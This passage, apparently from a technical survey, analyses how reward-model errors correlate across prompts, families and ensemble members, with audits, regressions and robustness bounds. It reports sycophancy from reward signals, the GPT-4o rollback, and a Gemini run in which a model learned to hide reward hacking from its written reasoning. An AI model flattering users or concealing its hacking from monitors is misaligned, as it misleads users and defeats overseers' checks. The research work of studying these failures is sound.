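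These estimates also provide a covariance matrix for the variance formula. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.6 from the advantage of every flattering response and then uses the reward model on new families. Uncertainty in this correction leaves an error shared by all the new families, with variance 0.067 (the square of 0.26). Each family's own deviation adds 0.248 and the individual response adds 0.055, for a total variance of 0.370. The correlation between errors in two different new families is 0.067/0.370, or 0.18, and within one family it is 0.85. With twenty families in the audit, the correlation between different families falls to 0.04.

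A clustered error bar measures only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. If a developer reports the average reward-model score of a new policy, an error common to every prompt family shifts the average without changing the error bar.

### Holding out whole families

Developers commonly test a reward model, or a correction to one, on randomly held-out data. This puts prompts from every family in both the training and test sets, so a method that learns each family's peculiarities will look accurate on the test set but may fail on a new family.

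In the table, the root-mean-square residual is 0.77 without any correction. If the auditor sets aside one prompt at a time and corrects it by the mean of the other two in its family, the remaining error is 0.29. If the auditor instead sets aside a whole family and corrects it by the mean of the other three families, the remaining error is 0.63. The 0.63 figure is the relevant one for a system that will receive kinds of requests the audit did not include.

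Surface cues differ between families. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for such cues, run separately on six subsets of RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. In the subset on staying focused, length and formatting marked the rejected responses. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals were the strongest cue, with an odds ratio of 161. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed the statistical test. The search examined the data without testing any particular reward model, so these are cues that a model could learn. A model that learned them would score higher on a random hold-out from the same subset.

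Holding out families does not reveal a bias that the raters have in every family. If the raters liked flattery, they liked it in the held-out families too, so a reward model that has learned to reward flattery will predict their choices better, and the error can be detected only with the trusted measure.

### Attributing the error to features

Residuals help predict a policy's behaviour once the auditor connects them to features of its responses that training can change, such as length, agreement with the user, formatting and expressed confidence. Some of these features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure the number of paragraphs. Measuring agreement with the user generally requires a human or a language model to label each response.

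Let $\Delta f_k$ be the difference in feature $k$ between two responses to the same prompt. The regression is

$$g=\sum_k (b_k+h_{k,c})\,\Delta f_k+u,$$

where $b_k$ is the error per unit of the feature across all families, $h_{k,c}$ is the departure from it in family $c$, and $u$ is what remains. In the table, where flattery is the only feature, $b$ is 0.6 and the standard deviation of $h$ is 0.5.

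*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a related quantity by regressing the reward model's score, rather than its error, on the features. The two quantities differ when a feature is partly a sign of quality. Suppose another hundred words raise the score by 0.5 and the true quality by 0.2. The score regression then gives 0.5 for length, but only 0.3 of that is error, so subtracting the full 0.5 would make the model undervalue long answers.

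As before, the shared part of the return error is the bias times the change in the average feature, now summed over features. If training raises the share of flattering responses from 20 to 60 percent, the reward model overstates the gain by the bias of 0.6 times the change of 0.4, or 0.24. After the developer subtracts this, the remaining error from uncertainty about $b$ has a standard deviation of about 0.10, provided the policy spreads its flattery over many families.

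Omitting a feature from a regression can distort the estimated reward errors for the other features. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. If a reward model overrates length by 0.2 per hundred characters, a regression on such responses that omits length would understate the error on flattery by about 0.25, because flattering answers are shorter and earn less of the length bonus. Comparing pairs of responses of equal length avoids the problem. Including both features in the regression also avoids it, if the audit has enough responses that are long and flattering or short and critical.

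### Evidence from controlled studies

Bharadwaj and colleagues built rewritten pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature and took the majority vote of three human judges on every pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average.

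The 39 percent conflict rate includes both shared and scattered errors. A better measure of the shared part is the difference between how often the model and the human majority chose the version with the feature, since conflicts in opposite directions cancel. The absolute difference averaged 20.5 percentage points, so about 30 of the 39 points were conflicts in each feature's dominant direction and 9 were in the other. For jargon and vagueness, the conflict rate exceeded 50 percent, and the models chose the version with the feature much more often than people did. For flattery, the models chose it slightly less often than people did but conflicted with them on about 41 percent of pairs, so most of those conflicts were scattered, at least when measured against human votes.

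Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial language models as judges and found that they chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore add a shared error that the human comparisons did not contain.

The training data partly explain the reward models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two responses used list formatting, people chose that response 65.5 percent of the time. Some of the models' preferences went well beyond people's. On the rewritten pairs, the features' average correlation was +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

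These biases have persisted despite attempts to remove them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also identified new biases, some towards the styles of particular language models and others related to the order of answers.

Studies of finished assistants suggest that flattery recurs across tasks and developers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that five assistants wrongly admitted mistakes when users questioned them, gave predictably biased feedback and repeated users' errors. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described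 deception or illegal acts. Neither study shows that the reward model caused the flattery, since an assistant can also learn it from its pretraining text.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company served them with a single default personality.

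OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

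Offline evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In terms of the regression above, nobody had collected data on the feature that training was increasing. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. But the test relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Adding more users would have made the estimate more precise but no less biased. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

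### A misplaced penalty in a Gemini training run

A shared error can also come from a mistake in how developers apply grading during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The penalty lowered the reward whenever the model openly discussed a shortcut, whatever the task.

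The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

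A developer who judged the run by the model's words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. But the misplaced penalty applied to those words, so they were no longer a trustworthy measure of hacking. The solutions were still trustworthy because the penalty did not act on them directly.

### Correcting a shared error

Once an auditor has found and measured a shared error, one change to the reward model can correct it everywhere, whereas finding one of 10,000 independent errors does nothing to fix the other 9,999. OpenAI's remedy was similarly general. Late on a Sunday, the company changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and the next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

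Corrections to reward models have worked with moderate amounts of data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used just 50 pairs of responses to identify six likely ways of exploiting a reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Further training based on these exploits improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. Fein and colleagues reduced targeted biases with a simple adjustment inside the reward model, which needed little labelled data and also worked on kinds of data it had not been fitted to.

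Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was always the worse one. The average difference between the models' and people's preference for the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The total rate of conflict fell less, from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, as one would expect if the retraining mainly removed the shared part. Conflict rose on flattery, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, and on list formatting, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The models had not been overrating these two features relative to human judges, and the retraining made them underrate both.

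A correction that looks right on pooled data can also be wrong in every family. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On general instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled over prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, the four strongest reward models ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, which were larger than before in the four strongest models.

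Removing one bias may also direct training towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a strong reward model with a length penalty. At the heaviest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, both stayed at their original levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the penalty a success. A plausible reason for the rise in confidence is that hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident.

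### Responses and biases the audit cannot see

Residuals describe only the responses the auditor collected, usually from the reference policy or a benchmark. If the reference policy gives a certain kind of response once in 1,000 times, an audit of 2,000 responses will contain about two examples on average and has a 14 percent chance of containing none. Training can make such responses common if the reward model overrates them. The regression does little to fix this, because a slope estimated on mild flattery may not hold for extreme flattery.

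Lamparth and colleagues prove a strong version of this limit. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction, true reward and audit data, and differ only in the reference policy. In one case, the correction succeeds cleanly. In another, it succeeds but also shifts a second bias. In a third, it replaces one bias with another and leaves the true return unchanged or lower. In the last, it overcorrects. No score computed from the audit data can distinguish these cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the data.

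The remedy is to collect data on the responses that optimizing against the reward model produces. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model in a short training run, or using it to pick the best of several responses, with at least two different reference policies. They then recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the output alongside correctness. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough of these results to establish that it had removed one bias without shifting another. Even a full check covers only the features someone thought to measure. Rewritten pairs can fill some gaps in advance, since the auditor can create responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

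The trusted measure may have its own errors. Because $\hat r - q = (\hat r - r) - (q - r)$, the audit measures only the difference between the reward model's errors and the trusted measure's errors. If the reward model overrates flattery by 0.6 and the experts overrate it by 0.5, the residual is 0.1, however many experts the auditor hires. Random disagreement among experts is less harmful, because it mostly adds variance to single responses and averages out.

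This overlap is common. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 human comparisons, found that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that training on the pooled comparisons still encourages sycophancy. Both findings can be true if people prefer the flattering answer when two answers are about equal in substance. Demographic differences explained only about 1 percent of how people judged, so recruiting a different mix of raters would probably not remove the bias.

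Measuring what happens after a conversation avoids some of this. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A rating of the response alone may not capture that effect, but such experiments are slow and expensive to run for every family of prompts. A second quality measure with different weaknesses can expose some errors in the first. Exact checkers don't reward flattery, but they work only where answers are checkable. In the table, code review comes closest to meeting that condition. Its average error is zero, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have missed the error of 1.2 on personal advice.

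## Using disagreement between reward models, and what it cannot detect

Trusted measurements are expensive, so developers often estimate a reward model's error without them. They train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and use the disagreement between the scores as the estimate. If five models score a response between 0.9 and 1.1, the developer trusts the average more than if the scores run from −1 to 3.

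### Building an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) build a typical ensemble in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They make five copies of a pretrained language model, give each a new output layer that produces a single number, and train every copy on the same comparisons. The copies differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the new layer and the order of the data.

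The developer then needs a rule for combining the scores. Coste and colleagues compare the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance across the models. The last two rules lower a response's score when the models disagree about it.

The models' scores also need a common baseline. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model may add 2 to the score of every response to a prompt while another adds nothing. The lowest score would then come from the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

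### Correlation between models and correlation between situations

So far, correlation has linked one reward model's errors in different situations. An ensemble adds another kind, between different models' errors on the same response. To see how the two combine, split the error of model $j$ in situation $i$ into independent parts:

$$e_{ij}=g+h_i+m_j+u_{ij}.$$

Here $g$ is the same for every model in every situation, $h_i$ is common to all the models but confined to situation $i$, $m_j$ is model $j$'s own bias, repeated in every situation, and $u_{ij}$ affects one model in one situation. Write $G$, $H$, $M$ and $U$ for their variances. Averaged over $J$ models and $n$ equally frequent situations, the error has variance

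$$G+\frac{H}{n}+\frac{M}{J}+\frac{U}{nJ}.$$

Averaging over more situations reduces $h_i$, and averaging over more models reduces $m_j$, but no amount of averaging reduces $g$. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels both $g$ and $h_i$. An error that all the models share across many situations therefore remains after averaging and does not show up in their disagreement.

Suppose each variance is 0.25, with five models and 100 situations. The average error has a standard deviation of 0.55, but an analyst who estimates that standard deviation from the differences between the five models' average scores will get about 0.22. With a thousand models and a million situations, the true standard deviation would still be 0.50, while the analyst's estimate would fall to about 0.02.

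If all the models learned from raters who favoured flattery, the resulting bias is part of $g$. If only one model overrates bulleted lists, that bias is part of $m_j$, and the ensemble can reveal it and reduce its effect.

### The effective number of models

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging achieves on a single response. Let each of $J$ models have error variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ now be the average correlation between two models' errors on the same response. The variance formula for situations applies with models in their place:

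$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of models, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent models whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. With $J=5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the correlation in the example above, the ensemble average has variance $0.6\sigma^2$, so the ensemble is equivalent to 1.67 independent models. Ten models would be equivalent to 1.82, and adding more cannot raise $J_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

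Now define disagreement as the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. If the models have the same constant for each prompt, its expected value is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho),$$

which is $0.4\sigma^2$ in the example. The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$, for a geometric reason. Treat the $J$ errors as the coordinates of a point, and draw the line on which all the coordinates are equal. The point's position along the line gives the error of the mean, and its distance from the line gives the disagreement. These directions are perpendicular, so measuring one component does not determine the other.

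An analyst who assumes the models err independently will multiply the disagreement by $J/(J-1)$ to estimate the variance of one model, which gives $0.5\sigma^2$, then divide by five to estimate the variance of the mean. The result, $0.1\sigma^2$, is a sixth of the true value, so the estimated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 2.4. High disagreement can also mislead, because it can come from large independent errors, which averaging reduces.

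### Why the scores cannot identify a common error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the reward models' scores, including the variance, can find the common error. Without the constants, model $j$'s score is $q+e_j$, where $q$ is the true quality of the response and $e_j$ is the model's error. For any function $h$ of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, every score would be the same if the true quality were $q+h$ and each model's error were $e_j-h$. Anything computed from the scores would also be the same, but the common error would differ by $h$.

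Suppose five reward models all score flattering answers 0.6 higher than plain ones. We can't tell from these scores whether flattery really adds 0.6 to quality or adds nothing and all five models are wrong.

Progress therefore requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about its errors. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a method that assumes a particular structure for quality and for the factors that distort all the models' scores. Under that assumption, it can separate quality from those factors without labels. But the result is only as reliable as the assumption, which can't be fully tested using the scores alone.

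### Outside anchors

An anchor is an outside measure of quality, such as the trusted measure in an audit. Subtracting it from each model's score gives an estimate of that model's error, but any noise in the anchor enters every estimate equally, so noise of variance $\tau^2$ looks exactly like an error common to all the models. In the example with $\sigma=1$, where the mean error has variance 0.6, an anchor with $\tau^2=0.5$ raises the apparent variance to 1.1 but doesn't change the disagreement between the models.

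Afrin and Shihab's remedy uses two anchors with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The auditor measures the mean error against each anchor and averages the product of the results:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

This holds if all the errors average zero and the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor's noise variance increased from 0 to 1. With two anchors, the estimate stayed at about 0.62.

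If both anchors make a mistake that the models do not, the estimate is too high. An error that the anchors share with the models is more dangerous, because it cancels from both differences and makes the estimate too low. An exact checker and expert labels are therefore a more credible pair of anchors than two similar language models. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The two reward models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

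### Picking the best of K responses

Developers often have a system draw $K$ responses and return the one with the highest score. This selects for favourable errors, just as choosing among candidate policies does. Suppose the tails of the mean error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen response's score then exceeds its quality, on average and apart from the prompt's constant, by at most

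$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

To prove the bound, let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the mean errors on the $K$ responses. For any $\lambda>0$, $e^{\lambda\max z_k}$ is at most the sum of the $e^{\lambda z_k}$, whose expectation is at most $Ke^{\lambda^2v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max z_k]\le \log K/\lambda+\lambda v/2$, and $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$ minimizes the right-hand side. The errors on different responses need not be independent. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the $K$ responses is at most twice the bound.

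The table uses $K=32$ and $\sigma=1$. The last two columns assume that quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality also has a standard deviation of 1.

| Ensemble | Variance $v$ | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| Five models, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
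| Unlimited models, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Five independent models | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The bound is loose, but it ranks the ensembles correctly. Five correlated models are a real improvement on one, but adding any number of similar models beyond that helps little.

The bound also grows slowly as more responses are searched. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises it by only 41 percent, provided that $v$ still describes the errors on those responses. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that depend on earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and keep the same tails given everything seen so far. Repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses on which the models are wrong.

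The stress test covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and $K$, with 50,000 simulated prompts for each. No average exceeded its bound. Because the simulated errors were normally distributed by design, this result confirms the algebra and the code but provides no evidence about real reward models.

### What ensembles have achieved in experiments

The first results for language reward models were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained model and was trained on a random half of the comparisons. They then used disagreement between members to choose which comparisons people should label. After 4,096 labels, these models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

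To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a known model, so they could calculate each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation explains only about 13 percent of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Their test could not detect bias in the original human labels, because the known model had learned from those labels and its own labels were treated as correct.

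Coste and colleagues got much better results with a different use of ensembles. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, trained five 44-million-parameter models on its preferences, and optimised against the five. In one version they flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved true quality over a single model by about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it. With noisy labels, heavy optimisation against the mean score eventually lowered true quality, a failure known as over-optimisation. Using either the lowest score or the variance penalty prevented this.

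In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models, measured as variance, grew to about two and a half times its initial value when the policy optimised the mean, but rose only about 20 percent under the variance penalty.

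This is good evidence that ensembles help against errors that differ between models. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because random flips do not favour any feature of the responses. Any bias towards flattery would have had to come from the training of the small models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out data from the same source, their accuracies typically varied by about one percentage point. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

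Ensembles performed better when their members differed in pretraining. On a Reddit summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat those of the reference policy 85.3 percent of the time on average. This rose to 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90 percent for those whose members differed in pretraining. These figures may be too favourable because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A second judge, an independently trained language model, also rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning.

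Even the diverse ensembles did not prevent several failures. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8 percent in the human data to roughly 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages copied from the source text. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid mistakes. Training against individual reward models produced the same failures. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from the training data, to responses where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

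*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, the policy trained on a growing ensemble converges to the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the policy converges instead to the best policy for the biased average.

Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models are consistent with this. Four models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the audit measured errors against a single held-out reward model, so that model's noise was counted as error the four had in common. Using four reward models instead of one to choose the best of 32 responses reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 with one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 with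 the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second.

In a separate test on mathematics problems with checkable answers, they tried every combination of five reward models. The full ensemble chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the five alternatives to averaging the scores, which included taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and CARE, chose significantly better answers than the average did. But the generator solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the test was unlikely to detect differences between these methods.

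They also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee that allows for sampling error. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance was 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017. The guaranteed limits were therefore no tighter than those the scoring scale already implied. Useful limits would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Correlated errors across model families

A natural response is to build the ensemble from different companies' models. Most of the evidence on this is about language models that answer questions or act as judges, not reward models trained on comparisons, but reward models are often built from the same companies' models.

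*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models that shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that, among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

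Correlated errors affect models used as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine language models from seven families. The judges classified how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they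 were right 90.9 percent of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent.

Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous items, for which the human majority is itself an unreliable reference. But Kohli's attempts to account for difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The effective number was also about 2 when the task was choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to reward modelling.

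More recent evidence points the same way, though it is limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. With so few questions, some of this overlap could be due to chance. Kohli's judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes overall, but if the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found has continued, the mistakes they still make overlap more.

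### Choosing members and using outside evidence

Adding one more model to an ensemble of $J$ lowers the variance of the mean error by

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{J(J+1)}.$$

Three to five members are enough for most purposes, because each added model lowers the variance of the average error by less than the one before. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the second model lowers it from 1 to 0.75, the fifth from 0.625 to 0.6, and the tenth by less than 0.006. Experiments show a similar pattern. Coste and colleagues saw a clear gain from three members to four and usually little from four to five, and Kohli's first five judges supplied 90 percent of the independence that all nine did.

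Lowering the correlation between models can help more than adding models. The average of three models with $\rho=0.3$ has a variance of 0.53, which is lower than that of five models with $\rho=0.5$. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining helped more than different fine-tuning, so a developer should start with models that already differ, for example in their pretraining data. Pretraining several models from scratch is expensive, so the practical option is to use existing models from different developers, even though their errors overlap. Different pretraining does not remove a bias in the comparisons used to train the reward models, however, so some of them should learn from a different kind of evidence, such as expert corrections or answers that a program has checked.

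The need to save memory and training time may lead developers to use reward models that share more of their parts. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) replaced three full models with one network that had three output layers. This prevented over-optimisation about as well as the full ensemble and used much less memory and training time. But the output layers all use the same internal features, so if those features don't distinguish confidence from accuracy, all three scores can be wrong in the same way.

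With any ensemble, the developer should spend some of the budget on outside labels, and not only where the models disagree, because labels chosen that way rarely cover a response that every model overrates. A better plan is to supplement the usual audit of the optimised policy's responses with an extra sample of those that all the models score highly. If experts rate many of these as poor, the developer has found a shared error that further voting among the models would not have revealed.

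## Choosing the set of reward functions to guard against

An audit or an ensemble gives a developer estimates of how large the reward errors are and how strongly they are correlated. To turn these estimates into a guarantee, the developer has to choose an uncertainty set, which is the set of reward functions the guarantee covers. The commonly used shapes for this set differ in which combinations of errors they allow, so the same data can yield a guaranteed gain under one shape and a possible loss under another.

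### From a set of errors to a penalty

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of reward errors the developer wants to allow, so that $\mathcal{R}$ contains $\hat r-e$ for every $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$. The return is linear in the reward, so

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d\cdot r \;=\; d\cdot\hat r-\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} d\cdot e .$$

The last term is a penalty that depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure $d$. Two sets of reward functions that give every policy the same penalty also give the same guarantees and the same robust policy. To guarantee an improvement over the reference policy, the developer replaces $d$ with $d^\pi-d^{\text{ref}}$. The adversary can then also reduce the improvement by raising the true reward of responses that the reference policy gives more often than $\pi$ does.

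### Separate limits for each situation

The simplest set puts an interval around each score, $|e(s,a)|\le\varepsilon(s,a)$. The adversary pushes every error to its limit, so the penalty is $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)$. In the example of 100 situations, the reward model predicts a gain of 0.5 from the risky action, and each error has a standard deviation of 1. Intervals of 1.645 standard deviations then guarantee only that the gain is at least −1.14.

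The developer needs only the spread of each individual error to set the widths. If the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, the resulting bound holds with at least 95 percent probability for any policy fixed in advance, whatever the correlation. This is because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. The bound is exact at $\rho=1$, since the errors then reach their limits together.

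An upper limit on the error that holds with high probability in each situation may not hold for the average error across situations, because rare errors can be large. Suppose each situation has a 4 percent chance of an error of 10 and otherwise has no error. An upper limit of 0 on the error then holds with 96 percent probability in every situation, but the average error over many situations is about 0.4.

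Intervals of the same width $\varepsilon$ around every score lower every policy's guaranteed return by the same amount, $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because total occupancy is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. The robust policy is therefore still the one that scores best on the reward model.

Because of the unknown constant for each prompt, separate intervals around two scores can allow far too much variation in the gap between them. For the ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained, intervals of 1.645 standard deviations around both scores on a reasoning prompt would let the adversary move the gap by about 7 points, although 1.645 standard deviations of the gap is 0.5. An s-rectangular set avoids this because it can limit the gap directly.

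A common s-rectangular set gives each state its own error budget $\alpha_s$, measured by a norm over the actions in that state. Gadot and colleagues list the penalty for this set as $\sum_s d(s)\,\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q$, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$. For $q=2$, a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has $\|\pi_s\|_2=1$, and one that splits its probability equally among four responses has $\|\pi_s\|_2=1/2$. The penalty is therefore smaller for policies that vary their responses to each prompt. This variety is a good defence only if the responses' errors are unrelated, so it doesn't help when all four responses are flattering and share the same error. In the running example, each situation has only one uncertain action, so the s-rectangular bound equals the interval bound.

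### Why a rectangular worst case is never milder

A rectangular set strengthens the adversary by letting it choose each state's rewards separately. The adversary can therefore make the rewards bad in every state at once, so the set includes shared errors.

To prove this, take any coupled set $\mathcal{R}$. For each state $s$, let $\mathcal{R}_s$ contain every list of rewards that some member of $\mathcal{R}$ assigns to the actions in $s$. The product $C(\mathcal{R})=\prod_s\mathcal{R}_s$ is rectangular. It contains $\mathcal{R}$, because each member's rewards in state $s$ belong to $\mathcal{R}_s$ by definition. It is also the smallest such set, because any rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{R}$ must contain every $\mathcal{R}_s$ and hence all their combinations. So $C(\mathcal{R})$ is the rectangular hull, and since a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher,

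$$\min_{r\in C(\mathcal{R})} d^\pi\cdot r\;\le\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d^\pi\cdot r\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

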